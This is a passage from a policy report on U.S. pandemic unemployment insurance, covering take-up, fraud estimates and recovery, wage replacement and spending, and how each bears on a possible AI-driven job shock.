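The 88 percent estimate is a better guide to the level of take-up than the 36 percent, because it starts from money that states paid out. But if criminals took more than Forsythe assumed when adjusting for fraud, fewer of the payments went to eligible people and the estimate is too high. It is also hard to reconcile with the 19 percent who said they had not applied because they were ineligible, since it implies that at most 12 percent of eligible people went without benefits. Some of that 19 percent may have been right that they were ineligible, or may have claimed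 later.

Underreporting could also explain part of the income gap in the table, as Larrimore and colleagues found that surveys missed more of the benefits of low-income workers. Claims records avoid this problem. In *Disparities in Access to Unemployment Insurance During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Bell, Hedin and colleagues (2023) found that a larger share of unemployed people received UI in richer California counties, and a smaller share in counties with more Black and Hispanic residents. These county comparisons suggest that the gaps were real, but they cannot show whether two people with the same work history had different chances of receiving benefits.

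Bell and colleagues also found that the average share of unemployed people drawing regular UI rose from around 20 percent before the pandemic to 60 percent during it. The share was over 90 percent in California and under 25 percent in Florida. These shares are lower than Forsythe's because they count all unemployed people, including those who don't qualify. Florida's short benefits explain much of its low figure. More than 20 percent of its claimants used up their regular benefits during 2020, compared with 6 percent nationally, according to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*. Some of them had probably moved on to the extra weeks of federal benefits, which the regular UI shares don't count.

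People could also lose benefits after they had qualified. A UI claim lasts one year, after which the claimant may have to file again. In California in spring 2021, about 464,000 people stopped drawing regular UI in the week their claim year ended, compared with about 28,000 who stopped one week earlier. That many people are unlikely to have found jobs in exactly that week.

### What PUA added

PUA made up roughly 40 percent of all claims once it was running. In JPMorgan Chase account records from six states, the median PUA recipient had received only $1,904 in wages by direct deposit in 2019, compared with $20,383 for the median regular UI recipient. The two groups' total incomes were closer, at about $29,000 and $39,000, so many PUA recipients had earned money that the wage-report system does not capture. The PUA group also included more young workers with short work histories and more older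 people who may have been partly retired.

Gig workers especially benefited. In late 2019, people who had earned money through online platforms were 61 percent more likely to receive unemployment insurance than other workers, perhaps because many had turned to gig work after losing a regular job. A year later, they were 138 percent more likely to receive it.

PUA still reached a smaller share of the people it was meant for than regular UI did. Among applicants in the Household Pulse Survey who were working when surveyed, 72 percent of the self-employed had received benefits, compared with 81 percent of private-sector employees. Forsythe estimates that 76 percent of eligible people received PUA, so about one in four got nothing from it.

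Both results are understandable. Congress had created a benefit for people whom states had no experience serving, and states had to build it during the busiest weeks in the history of UI. Ganong and colleagues suggest keeping a permanent version of PUA so that states could work out the procedures in quieter times.

### People who file no tax return

The IRS could not automatically pay people who were missing from its records. Many very poor households earn too little to have to file a tax return, and unless they received Social Security or a similar federal benefit, the IRS did not know where to send their money. In June 2020, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities estimated that 12 million people were at risk of missing the first check for this reason. About 9 million of them were in households receiving food stamps or Medicaid, so state agencies already had their names and addresses.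 The IRS opened an online form for non-filers in April and wrote to about 9 million people in September.

The advance Child Tax Credit had the same weakness. Parents with no earnings were entitled to the full amount in 2021, many for the first time, but the IRS could send monthly payments only to families already in its records, including those who had used the 2020 form. Others had to file a return or sign up online, which was especially hard for people without a computer or a fixed address.

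Togo had much less information to work with. Its Novissi program, which started in April 2020, let people apply by dialing a short code on a basic mobile phone and sent the money to the same phone. At first the government used a recent voter register, which listed people's occupations, to find informal workers in places under lockdown. When it extended the program to poor rural areas, it had no register of household incomes to help it find the poorest people there.

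Researchers working with Togo's government used satellite images to identify the poorest districts. They then trained a model on phone surveys and mobile-phone records to estimate how much each subscriber consumed, and the program paid those the model ranked as poorest. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, *Nature*, 2022) compared this method with others by counting the poor people each wrongly left out. The phone method wrongly left out 4 to 21 percent fewer poor people than the geographic methods the government had considered, but 9 to 35 percent more than methods that would have required a full register of households, which Togo did not have.

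Novissi shows that a government can pay people quickly even without tax records, though with more mistakes. But its model used phone data to estimate who was poor, and an office worker who lost a well-paid job last week may not look poor in that data for months.

### State systems in 2026

Congress tried to repair the state systems in March 2021 with $2 billion to fight fraud, speed up payments and make access fairer. It halved this funding in 2023, and in 2025 the Trump administration took back money that had already gone to states. Evermore concludes that state systems are still unprepared for mass unemployment. She writes for an advocacy group that wants a broader program, but the cuts are a matter of record.

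How well the systems handle ordinary claims is a poor guide to how they would cope with a surge. New claims ran at 200,000 to 250,000 a week over the year to March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). States handled a similar number without difficulty just before the pandemic, then failed within weeks when claims surged.

A fast automation shock might produce a smaller surge in claims than the pandemic did. On the fast path in Levy Yeyati's model, AI displaces about 15 million people in the peak year, or roughly 290,000 a week. If all of them filed for UI, total new claims would be around 500,000 a week, far below the spring 2020 peak. Old computers could probably process that many regular claims, though the load would last much longer than in 2020 and would be heavier if employers made most of their cuts in a recession.

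A new program would be harder because, if Congress waited for the shock before asking states to pay people outside regular unemployment insurance, states would again have to write new rules and software while claims were rising. The delays in Pandemic Unemployment Assistance are the best guide to what would happen.

### Who would be missed in an AI shock

Contractors and freelancers would be the largest group outside regular UI. About 16.5 million Americans were self-employed in 2025, and Equitable Growth notes that official data may undercount independent contractors. Another 4.8 million people worked part-time in July 2025 because they could not find full-time work or their employer had cut their hours, and some of them would have earned too little to qualify. Senate Democrats introduced a bill in October 2026 that would bring more kinds of workers into regular UI (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment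 benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

Employees who qualify might still not claim. In 2022, nearly 75 percent of unemployed people did not apply for UI, and experts told Fortune in March 2026 that the figure was still about right. Many of them would not have qualified, but others misunderstood the rules. Professionals with degrees would probably manage the application better than clerical workers without degrees, judging by the success rates in 2020.

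Payments based on tax records would reach most freelancers, because they file returns, but those returns show last year's income. An unmarried analyst with no children who earned $104,000 last year and lost the job in March would have been above the $99,000 cutoff for the first stimulus check. The analyst could have claimed the money on the following year's return, many months after needing it.

New graduates could miss both unemployment benefits and stimulus checks. In 2024, about 1.2 million people went from high school into the labor market, 352,000 completed an associate's degree and 1.2 million earned a bachelor's degree. Those who cannot find a first job have no earnings on which to base a UI claim. PUA covered some people with little work history, but its later rules required proof of a job, self-employment or a qualifying job offer, which a graduate still looking for a first job would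 not have had. The first two stimulus checks also excluded adults whose parents claimed them as dependents, as many students' parents do. The third round included them but sent the money to their parents.

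## How much was lost to fraud and error?

About an eighth of the unemployment benefits that states paid during the pandemic went to fraud. Mistakes by claimants and state offices cost billions more, and very little of the money has been recovered. The stimulus checks had far fewer problems, mostly because the IRS already knew whom it was paying.

### How auditors estimated the fraud

In September 2023, GAO estimated that fraud in unemployment insurance (UI) totaled between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of all benefits from April 2020 to May 2023. It had to estimate the total because a successful fraud looks like an ordinary claim. Its staff reviewed a sample of payments and matched them against other federal databases for signs of fraud, then used statistical techniques to infer the amount of fraud in the payments they had not examined. They also built a model of claims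 and economic conditions.

The range reflects a 95 percent confidence interval, which allows for the chance that the sample contained unusually many or few fraudulent payments. It does not cover mistakes in judging which sampled payments were fraudulent. GAO tried to limit those mistakes by using several data sources and validity checks.

Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023) reports that the Labor Department objected to the sampling and wrote that GAO's model "likely overestimates the level of fraud." GAO disagreed, pointing to the confidence interval and the validity checks, but conceded that probably nobody will ever know the full amount. GAO's range is still the best guide because it covers both regular UI and the emergency programs in every state, and does not depend on states having detected the fraud.

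### Why other figures are so different

Nine months earlier, GAO had used a much cruder method to estimate a minimum of over $60 billion. The Labor Department had estimated fraud in regular UI from July 2020 to June 2021, and the low end of its estimate was 7.6 percent of payments. GAO told Congress that it applied that rate to the $878 billion that all the programs had paid out. This treated Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) as no riskier than regular UI, though PUA was much easier to defraud. The department's inspector general reached a similar figure, over $76 billion, in February 2023, according to RealClearPolicy's *Up to 135 billion in pandemic unemployment fraud and still counting* (2023).

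In 2021, Blake Hall, the head of ID.me, gave the highest well-known figure, $400 billion. His company sells identity checks to state unemployment offices, so it stood to gain from alarm about fraud. The figure would mean that thieves took nearly half of all benefits, and a congressional investigation later found no sound basis for it.

At the other extreme, states had identified only $5.3 billion of fraud by March 2023. A state has to investigate a claim before it can record an overpayment as fraud, and the Labor Department's *UIPL 13-25* acknowledges that this is especially hard when an identity thief is unknown. The official counts can also miss large amounts of fraud. In 2021, California reported $11 billion in confirmed fraud, 95 percent of it in PUA. But AEI's *Pandemic unemployment fraud data continue to amaze* points out that federal tables list only $43 million of PUA overpayments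 of any kind found by the state.

| Estimate | Who made it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $5.3 billion | States, to March 2023 | Fraud that states had formally identified |
| $45.6 billion | Inspector general, September 2022 | Payments with one of four warning signs |
| Over $60 billion | GAO, December 2022 | A minimum, based on regular UI's fraud rate |
| Over $76 billion | Inspector general, February 2023 | Money "likely paid to fraudsters" |
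| $100 billion to $135 billion | GAO, September 2023 | Fraud in all programs, from a sample |
| $400 billion | Head of ID.me, 2021 | A guess with no sound basis |

### Fraud and honest error

An *improper payment* is one that should not have been made, or that was too large or too small. Fraud is the deliberate part, and it takes two forms, according to Labor Department definitions quoted by the National Employment Law Project (NELP). In eligibility fraud, people lie about their own circumstances, for example by claiming benefits while working. In identity fraud, someone claims benefits in another person's name or takes over an existing claim.

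Errors are more ordinary than fraud: a waiter who goes back for two shifts might report the pay in the wrong week, or a state clerk might enter the wrong wage. UI had a serious problem with improper payments long before the pandemic. The improper payment rate was 10.6 percent in fiscal year 2019, 18.9 percent in 2021 and 22.2 percent in 2022. These official rates left out PUA. In August 2023, the Labor Department separately estimated that 35.9 percent of PUA payments were improper.

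States can waive repayment when an overpayment was not the claimant's fault, and one common cause of such overpayments is confusing agency rules, according to NELP's *Understanding and Improving Overpayment Waivers for Federal and State Unemployment Insurance Benefits*. By spring 2026, states had waived about $13.7 billion across the three largest emergency programs. Michigan accounted for $5.2 billion of that, partly because it had approved people for COVID-related reasons that federal officials later rejected.

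States are not allowed to waive fraudulent overpayments, but in September 2025 the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General reported that some had done so. Some of the money recorded as lost to honest error was therefore lost to fraud.

### Why the losses were so large

PUA had the weakest checks. Applicants could initially certify their own eligibility without providing evidence of past work or income. In regular UI, an employer can object if a thief claims benefits in the name of someone who still works there. Freelancers have no employer to do this, and states had no wage records for them.

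By April 2026, states had found overpayments equal to 19 percent of PUA benefits, 8 percent of the weekly supplement and 4 percent of the extra weeks of benefits, based on the Department of Labor's *Pandemic Overpayments Established and Recovered by State* (2026). These figures combine fraud with error, and the California example suggests that the true share for PUA is higher.

Back-dating made each false claim more valuable because it let a thief collect months of benefits in one payment. A claim filed in mid-July 2020 and back-dated to the end of March would bring fifteen weeks of the $600 supplement, or $9,000, on top of the PUA benefit. Honest workers needed back-dating, though, because many had lost their income weeks before their state was ready to take PUA claims.

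Thieves could also use one stolen identity to file claims in several states. The Department of Labor OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) describes a Nigerian man and his partners who bought stolen personal details on criminal internet forums between March and July 2020. They tried to obtain about $10 million and received more than $1.5 million. A court ordered the man to repay 15 state agencies. Some thieves had inside help. In Michigan, state workers and a contractor removed fraud blocks from claims in exchange for bribes, releasing more than $2.8 million.

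Many of the false claims were unsophisticated. The $45.6 billion in the table covers claims filed in several states under one Social Security number, claims in the names of dead people and federal prisoners, and claims linked to suspicious email accounts. Some of these payments were probably legitimate, and other frauds had none of these features. States can check for all four features by computer before paying, but in 2020 many had not yet set up such checks.

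### What tighter checks cost

The law that renewed PUA in December 2020 required proof of employment or self-employment, or of a job about to start. It also required states to verify applicants' identities and barred new applicants from back-dating claims to before December 1. A federally funded identity service had been available to states since July 2020, and 41 were using it by October 2022.

These checks made fraud harder but did not end it. Between August 2020 and August 2022, a group based in Florida submitted at least 357 false applications to California and stole at least $4.8 million. To pass the ID.me check, its members put their own photos on counterfeit driver's licenses that carried the victims' details.

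Fraud checks also caught people who had done nothing wrong. Around the end of 2020, California froze about 1.1 million claims it considered suspicious. More than half later proved legitimate, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office. Hundreds of thousands of people therefore lost their income during a winter surge of the virus until they could prove who they were.

Even a fairly accurate fraud check can stop many honest claims, because honest claimants greatly outnumber fraudulent ones. If 12 percent of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, a check that catches 90 percent of them but also flags 10 percent of honest claims will stop 10,800 fraudulent claims and 8,800 honest ones. In that case, 45 percent of the people whose payments stop are entitled to them. A state that uses such a check needs enough staff to clear those people within days. In 2020, states did not have enough staff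 even for ordinary claims.

### Stimulus checks and employer loans

The IRS calculated each stimulus payment from records that mostly predated the March 2020 law, so people had little opportunity to lie to get more money. The best-known mistake was sending payments to people who had died. By the end of April 2020, the IRS had made nearly 1.1 million of these payments, worth almost $1.4 billion, or about half of one percent of the first round.

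The checks were also safer because the IRS did not have to find out whether anyone had just lost a job.

The Paycheck Protection Program, which worked through banks and online lenders, was more like PUA. Firms certified their own need for the money, and lenders had little reason to question them because the government guaranteed the loans. In 2023, the Small Business Administration's inspector general estimated that $64 billion of these loans, or 8 percent, were potentially fraudulent, along with $136 billion of the disaster loans that the agency made directly. The agency's own estimate for both programs was $36 billion. Investigators were still working through these loans in 2026, when the government barred about 870,000 people suspected of fraud from future federal loans (CBS News, *Vance announces about 870,000 people suspected of defrauding COVID-era programs barred*, 2026).

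### Canada paid first and checked later

Canada openly chose speed over checking eligibility before payment. People applied for its C$2,000 emergency benefit online or by phone, declared that they qualified, and usually had the money within days. The government planned to compare their declarations with tax records afterwards.

In December 2022, Canada's Auditor General reported on several pandemic programs for workers and employers that had paid out C$210.7 billion. The audit found C$4.6 billion in overpayments to individuals who did not qualify and called for investigation of at least another C$27.4 billion. More than half of the C$27.4 billion had gone to employers through the wage subsidy, and the tax agency disputed the employer figure.

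Together the two amounts make up 15 percent of spending, about the same as the top of GAO's range for the United States. But the Canadian total and GAO's range measure different things, because much of the C$27.4 billion may turn out to be legitimate, and the rest includes honest mistakes as well as fraud.

The auditor concluded that the programs had delivered money quickly and prevented a rise in poverty. She mainly criticized the checking afterwards, which she found too slow and too limited. The government had collected about C$2.3 billion by then.

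Checking eligibility later also caused trouble for people who had acted in good faith. The early guidance did not make clear that self-employed people had to subtract their expenses before counting income toward the C$5,000 minimum. Many received letters warning that they might have to repay everything. In February 2021, the government let self-employed people keep the money if they qualified based on their income before expenses.

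Canada's experience supports leaving many income checks until after payment, as long as governments verify applicants' identities first. If a real person turns out to have earned too little to qualify, the tax agency can bill them or withhold a future refund. If the applicant used a stolen identity, the only person the agency can bill is the victim.

### How much has come back

By April 2026, states had identified about $62.6 billion of overpayments in the three largest emergency programs, including both fraud and error, and had recovered only $5.5 billion, or 9 percent. Excluding the debts they waived, they recovered 11 percent. The state figures are rough (Vermont reports recovering almost three times as much in PUA overpayments as it identified), and the Labor Department is still reconciling them.

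An even smaller share of the stolen money has been recovered. In May 2023, states reported recovering $1.2 billion in fraudulent payments, about 1 percent of GAO's fraud estimate. Even if all of the $5.5 billion were recovered fraudulent payments, the share would be only 4 to 6 percent.

The largest recent recoveries involve money that criminals never withdrew. In August 2025, the Department of Labor (2025) announced that a bank had returned about $520 million in frozen payments to Maryland. In June 2026, the Department of Labor (2026) announced that another $512 million from Maryland had gone back to the U.S. Treasury.

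More money may be recovered. The inspector general's 2026 report identifies over $1.3 billion still linked to 6.5 million prepaid benefit cards, of which $912 million may come from fraud. States had already collected part of this money as unclaimed property. The review had covered only two of the four banks involved. The same report lists $810 million in "monetary accomplishments" over six months, but that total covers all Labor Department programs and includes fines and court-ordered sums that offenders may never pay.

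Prosecutors are also running out of time. The usual limit for federal fraud cases is five years, so the first pandemic cases began to expire in March 2025. That month, the House passed H.R. 1156, which would have doubled the limit to ten years and taken back money meant for fraud prevention. The longer limit had not become law by May 2026, when a House committee sent a second bill, H.R. 8873, to the full chamber.

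H.R. 8873 contains the same ten-year limit and would set up a task force to recover money from frozen cards. The House Ways and Means Committee approved the bill 41 to 0, and the House then passed it by unanimous consent, according to the committee's *House Approves Bipartisan Ways & Means Legislation to Recover Nearly $1 Billion* (2026). When the committee published that announcement on June 29, 2026, the Senate still had to consider the bill.

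The bill would not revive cases that had expired before it became law, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The emergency programs closed in early September 2021, so the five-year limit had run out for most individual claims by September 2026. An extension passed after that would help mainly with late payments and long-running conspiracies. (Fraud that affects a bank already has a ten-year limit.)

Even a prompt extension of the time limit for prosecution would have recovered little money. The CBO (2026) expected the extension to bring in an extra $10 million over ten years. It also expected little from the task force, because states and federal agencies were already trying to recover the frozen funds. Most of the money is gone, so the case for more time to prosecute rests on punishment and deterrence.

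### What would happen in an AI shock

Several causes of the losses resulted from hurried decisions by Congress and the states, which could make better decisions in advance.

| Cause of loss in 2020 | Would it recur? | What could fix it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declared eligibility | Yes, if Congress again improvises a benefit for freelancers | A permanent program that uses tax records |
| Back-dated claims | Less likely to be necessary if the program already exists | A limit on back-dating and a review of large first payments |
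| No employer check | Only for freelancers and contractors | Payment records from clients and online platforms |
| Claims in several states, or for dead people and prisoners | Yes, wherever states do not compare records | Automatic matching before the first payment |
| Stolen identities | Yes, and probably on a larger scale | Better online checks, with an option to verify in person |

Proof of past income would be the easiest to improve. Freelancers file tax returns, and many clients and platforms report their payments to freelancers. A state with access to those records could check an applicant's earnings from last year. It would still have to rely on applicants to report that they had lost work, so eligibility fraud would remain possible.

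Stolen identities are a harder problem because thieves can use AI too. Student aid fraud suggests what unemployment offices might face. In June 2025, the Associated Press reported that criminals were enrolling in online college courses under stolen names, using AI chatbots to do the coursework, and collecting the financial aid. California's community colleges counted 1.2 million fraudulent applications in 2024, which led to about 223,000 suspected fake enrollments. Nobody knows how many of these involved AI, and an unemployment claim requires different evidence. But a chatbot that can pass for a student for several weeks could also answer an unemployment office's routine questions.

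AI also makes it easier to forge the photos and documents that online identity checks rely on. The Florida group had to make its fake licenses and use its members' own faces, which limited how many claims it could file. Image generators weaken that limit. In-person checks are much harder to automate, but they take longer and are difficult for people who live far from an office or cannot travel. One compromise would be to pay most applicants after an online check and require an in-person check only for doubtful cases, with a short deadline for a decision.

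The federal government is paying for some of this work. The Labor Department's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $25 million to sustain national online and in-person identity checks, according to FedScoop. This is small compared with losses of at least $100 billion. Congress has cut other fraud-prevention money, which GAO warned would hurt future efforts, according to Route Fifty's *Pandemic unemployment insurance fraud could have cost $135B, says government watchdog* (2023).

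In June 2026 the Labor Department told states to act on fraud or risk losing administrative funds, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *US tells states to deal with unemployment fraud* (2026). California's governor blamed the pandemic losses on the first Trump administration's lax rules and rushed payments. The threat may push slow states to improve, but cutting the funds would take money from the offices that check claims.

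## How much lost pay was replaced, and how was it spent?

The $600 supplement raised the median replacement rate from about 50 percent to 145 percent. With the later $300 supplement, the rate was about 100 percent. Bank records suggest that unemployed households spent 27 to 42 cents of each extra dollar within a month, faster than most households spent their stimulus checks.

### Why everyone got the same amount

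Congress settled for a flat $600 in March 2020 because state computers were old. The computers were still an obstacle in July, when the $600 was about to expire and the Trump administration proposed a benefit worth about 70 percent of each worker's lost wages. NPR's *State Unemployment Agencies Could Take Months To Adapt To WH Proposal* (2020) describes memos to Congress explaining the difficulty. The association of state workforce agencies expected most states to need 8 to 20 weeks to make the change. The Labor Department had said in May that it "strongly" opposed such a formula, partly because states would struggle to collect the wage information.

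Congress did not reach an agreement, and the supplement lapsed. About 30 million people were drawing benefits that averaged $900 a week, and NPR reported that the average would fall to $300. The replacement rate for a worker with a median income dropped by nearly 90 percentage points, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Analysis Finds Massive Drop in Wage Replacement Rates*.

The flat sum helped low earners most. While the $600 lasted, benefits typically replaced over 200 percent of lost pay for workers in the bottom fifth of the pay scale. Ganong and colleagues point out that this was unfair to people who kept working. Cashiers who stayed in their jobs often earned less than laid-off cashiers received, and ran a greater risk of catching the virus.

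### Three workers and one supplement

Suppose a state pays half of former wages, up to $500 a week. The table shows what three workers would receive, with the replacement rate in brackets.

| Former weekly pay | Regular benefit | With $300 added | With $600 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant worker, $500 | $250 (50%) | $550 (110%) | $850 (170%) |
| Office administrator, $1,000 | $500 (50%) | $800 (80%) | $1,100 (110%) |
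| Financial analyst, $2,500 | $500 (20%) | $800 (32%) | $1,100 (44%) |

With the $600 supplement, the restaurant worker gets $350 a week more than their job paid, while the analyst gets $1,400 a week less. No flat supplement suits both, because the $1,250 needed to bring the analyst up to 70 percent of their former pay would bring the restaurant worker to three times theirs.

A 70 percent formula would add $100 a week for the restaurant worker, $200 for the administrator and $1,250 for the analyst. The total of $1,550 is less than the $1,800 cost of three flat supplements, but four-fifths of it would go to the analyst, who earned the most. Congress might well refuse to spend the money that way. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said that nobody would get a supplement of more than $600 under the administration's proposal. With that limit, the analyst would still have received $1,100 in total,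 or 44 percent of former pay. The proposal would have cut benefits for low earners without raising them for displaced professionals.

### What a percentage formula would require

To pay a set share of former wages, a state has to know what each claimant earned per week. But employers report wages by the quarter, so someone who started a $2,500-a-week job halfway through a quarter can appear to have earned $1,250 a week. Freelancers don't appear in these reports, so the state would need their tax returns. The state's computer system then has to calculate a different supplement for every claimant, in every program, and adjust it when someone picks up part-time work.

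During the pandemic, more than half of the states still relied on fifty-year-old mainframes, according to The Century Foundation's *Our Unemployment System Needs Modernizing. Trump Is Doing the Opposite*. Ganong and colleagues suggest that the federal government build the technology and let states use it. They favor a percentage formula over a flat sum because it would probably discourage work less.

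Raising the maximum benefit would be a simpler way to help higher earners. States already calculate half of a worker's pay before applying the maximum, so raising the maximum from $500 to $1,250 would increase the share of the analyst's pay that benefits replace from 20 percent to 50 percent, without any new wage data. It would not help freelancers or the other two workers, whose benefits are at or below the old maximum.

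### How unemployed households spent the money

The best evidence on spending comes from the accounts of JPMorgan Chase customers. Ganong, Greig and colleagues (2022), in *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits*, started with 44 million households with a Chase checking account and identified about 1.46 million periods of unemployment benefits in 2020. They could see each household's weekly pay, benefits and spending, and its month-end account balance. Their main measure of spending covers cards, cash, paper checks and electronic payments. It leaves out debt payments, including mortgages, and most large financed purchases, such as cars.

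The sample includes only people who received benefits by direct deposit, though about half of all benefits in 2020 went out on prepaid cards. The researchers also required steady account activity and pre-pandemic earnings of at least $12,000 a year. The people they left out were probably poorer and quicker to spend, so the researchers regard their estimates as a minimum.

The long delays at state offices made it possible to measure the effect of benefits separately from the effect of losing a job. The researchers took households whose paychecks all stopped at the end of March 2020. Some began receiving benefits in early April, while others waited until early June. They then compared how much each group's spending had changed between March and May:

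MPC = (extra spending by the prompt group) ÷ (extra benefits the prompt group received)

The result was 0.42. If the prompt group had received $3,000 more in benefits by then, for example, it would have spent $1,260 more.

The comparison is valid only if the length of the wait was unrelated to how people would have spent anyway. That seems reasonable, because the two groups had spent similar amounts before their benefits began and overwhelmed state offices had little chance to sort claims by need. But people still waiting could expect back pay, and some may have kept spending in anticipation, in which case the true MPC is higher than 0.42.

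The researchers repeated the analysis each time the supplement changed, usually comparing unemployed households with employed ones with similar incomes that received their stimulus checks on the same date. They also divided households by their account balances in 2018.

| Change in benefits | Comparison group | One-month MPC | Low savings in 2018 | High savings in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First benefits arrive, spring 2020 | Unemployed, still waiting | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
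| $600 ends, July 2020 | Employed | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| $300 begins, January 2021 | Employed | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| $300 ends early, June 2021 | Employed | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| $300 ends early, June 2021 | Unemployed in states that kept it | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| $300 ends on schedule, September 2021 | Employed | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

The estimates for summer 2021 are weaker evidence than the others. They rely on only the minority of claimants who stayed on regular UI, because most claimants lost their whole benefit at the same time as the $300 supplement.

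People usually cut their spending when they lose a job. While the $600 supplements lasted, unemployed households spent more than they had before and saved part of the money, even as employed households cut back. In a model that reproduces these patterns, a worker who was unemployed from April through July 2020 and received $10,200 in supplements had spent $4,080 of it by the end of July and $5,400 by the end of October. The supplements account for about a fifth of the recovery in total consumer spending by the end of July 2020, and the same study finds that they had only a small effect on how quickly people found work.

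### Stimulus checks

Most estimates for the stimulus checks are lower. Parker, Schild and colleagues (2022), in *Economic Impact Payments and Household Spending during the Pandemic*, used a national survey of household spending. Households spent 5 to 16 percent of the first check on everyday goods and services, and about 24 percent on purchases of all kinds, during the three-month period in which it arrived. The share was similar for the second check, but spending barely rose in response to the third. Results for these later checks are less reliable because many people in the survey seem not to have reported receiving them.

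Households with less than $2,000 in easily available money spent the first check at about two and a half times the rate of households with $2,000 to $12,500, and those with more than $12,500 hardly changed their spending. People whose jobs could not be done from home also spent more of it. Parker and colleagues conclude that most of the money did not meet an urgent need. The government had sent about 145 million payments by mid-2020, while employment fell by 22 million.

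Studies of bank and card data find faster spending. *Income, Liquidity, and the Consumption Response to the 2020 Economic Stimulus Payments* (Baker, Farrokhnia and colleagues, 2023) finds that users of a finance app spent 14 cents of each stimulus dollar in the first week and 25 to 30 cents over three months. Other such studies find that people spent 40 percent or more within weeks. Many of these studies follow people with low incomes, who tend to spend more of any payment, and some may count repayment of old debts as new spending. The survey probably gives a better national average, while the account data are better for low-income households.

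Economists Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Michael Stepner estimated that families earning over $78,000 would spend only $45 of the $600 second check (News 9, 2021). Spending by households below that income rose by almost 8 percentage points in two weeks. They used this to argue for targeting the next round more narrowly. Sahm (2022) objects that they had less than a month of spending data, and defends sending $1,400 to everyone who had received $600. Later evidence gives some support to both sides. Parker and colleagues also found little early spending by households with large savings, but their estimates suggest that after roughly three more months people had spent about 45 percent of the first check and 60 percent of the second. These longer-term estimates are imprecise.

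### The case for paying the unemployed first

The fairest comparison of benefits with checks would use the same households and the same definition of spending. Ganong and colleagues report that research on the Chase accounts, which comes close to this, also found a lower MPC for checks than for unemployment benefits. Their explanation is that benefits go to people who have just lost income and continue for weeks or months, whereas a check arrives once and goes mostly to people who still have jobs.

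The unemployed also seem quicker to spend for reasons unrelated to their current bank balance. The supplements moved the median unemployed household from the 35th to the 65th percentile of savings, but it kept spending freely. People with little saved in 2018 still spent about twice as much of each extra dollar two or three years later as people who had saved more. In the model, about two-thirds of the difference in marginal propensity to consume between unemployed and employed households comes from their current finances, and one-third from lasting traits such as impatience.

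Ganong and colleagues use these results to argue for a one-time payment to people who lose their jobs in a recession. In their model, the last dollar of a $2,000 payment to the unemployed raises spending by more than the first dollar of a check sent to everyone. A government trying to raise spending would therefore do better to pay each unemployed person $2,000 before paying anyone else.

They acknowledge that a payment at the start of unemployment does little for people who are still out of work a year later, and that a large one might tempt employers and workers to fake layoffs. Speed is another problem, since the IRS sent checks within days while some UI claimants waited months for benefits. Universal checks also reach people whom UI misses. Parker and colleagues suggest a compromise that would keep the speed of the checks but exclude people who had no job to lose, such as retirees.

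The argument also depends on whether the economy needs more spending. If AI cut jobs while output kept growing, the government might have no reason to boost demand, and extra spending could push up prices. The reason to pay displaced workers would then be their lost income, regardless of how quickly they spent the money.

### Poverty and hardship

Unemployment benefits lowered the official poverty rate in 2020 by 1.4 percentage points, and by 2.5 points among Black households, according to research that Ganong and colleagues cite. The true effect was probably larger, because the survey used to calculate the official rate recorded only about 40 percent of the benefits.

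The official rate also excludes tax credits, including the stimulus checks. Under the Census Bureau's broader measure, which counts them, child poverty rose from 5.2 percent in 2021, the year of the third check and the monthly child credit, to 12.4 percent in 2022, after both had ended. Higher prices contributed to the increase, but the loss of the payments was the main change in family incomes.

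Many families came out of the pandemic with more savings than they had before it. At the end of 2021, low-income Chase customers still had balances 65 percent above their 2019 level. UI accounts for only part of the increase, because stimulus checks, the child tax credit, rent relief and pauses on debt payments also contributed.

People who were still unemployed when their aid ended had a harder time. Their spending fell as soon as the $600 supplement stopped, then rose briefly in September when the Lost Wages Assistance payments arrived. In summer 2021, researchers followed about 19,000 mostly low-income users of the pay-advance app Earnin as 26 states withdrew federal benefits early. Over eight weeks, the average unemployed user in those states lost $1,385 in benefits, gained $93 in earnings and cut spending by $678, or 20 percent. They presumably covered the remaining $614 by borrowing,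 drawing on savings or getting help from others.

### Would people facing permanent loss spend or save?

Unemployed people in 2020 saved less of their temporary benefits than standard economic theory predicts. In that theory, someone who expects to earn less for years saves most of a temporary payment. Households also did little to prepare for the end of the $600 supplement, even though the end date was in the law. To reproduce this behavior in their model, Ganong and colleagues had to assume that each change in benefits came as a surprise and that unemployed people discounted the future at 22 percent a year, twice the rate for the general population.

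Some evidence suggests that permanently displaced workers would also spend income support. People who returned to their old employer had nearly the same spending patterns as people who did not. In Brazil, workers who received severance pay between 2010 and 2012 increased their spending when they lost their jobs, even though they had good reason to expect a lower income. Far fewer unemployed people returned to their old jobs before the pandemic, yet Chase customers then spent at least as much of each dollar of regular benefits as they later spent of each dollar of the supplements.

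None of this tests a fast automation shock directly. Many of the people who never went back to their old employer in 2020 had probably expected to, and jobs like theirs soon returned elsewhere. An accountant who believed that AI had permanently reduced the demand for accountants might spend more cautiously. In an earlier version of their paper, Baker and colleagues found that people who expected to lose a job or have their benefits cut spent less of their stimulus checks, even though the unemployed as a group spent freely.

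### Mortgages and savings

Higher earners usually have more savings, which weakens the case for boosting spending through large payments to them. In every comparison in the bank-account study, people with high savings spent 18 to 29 cents of each extra dollar in the first month, about half as much as people with low savings. People with high savings can also wait longer for help.

But their bills are larger too. Suppose the analyst from the earlier example has a $3,000 monthly mortgage payment, $3,000 of other essential costs and $12,500 in savings, and ignore taxes. Regular UI pays about $2,170 a month, so the savings run out in a little over three months. With the $600 supplement, benefits rise to about $4,770 a month and the savings last ten months. Benefits equal to 70 percent of former pay would cover all essential costs.

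Parker and colleagues found almost no response to the first stimulus check among households with more than $12,500 in savings. Most of those households still had their jobs. Savings that let a working family set aside a $1,200 check would not be enough to get an unemployed analyst through the 26 weeks of regular UI.

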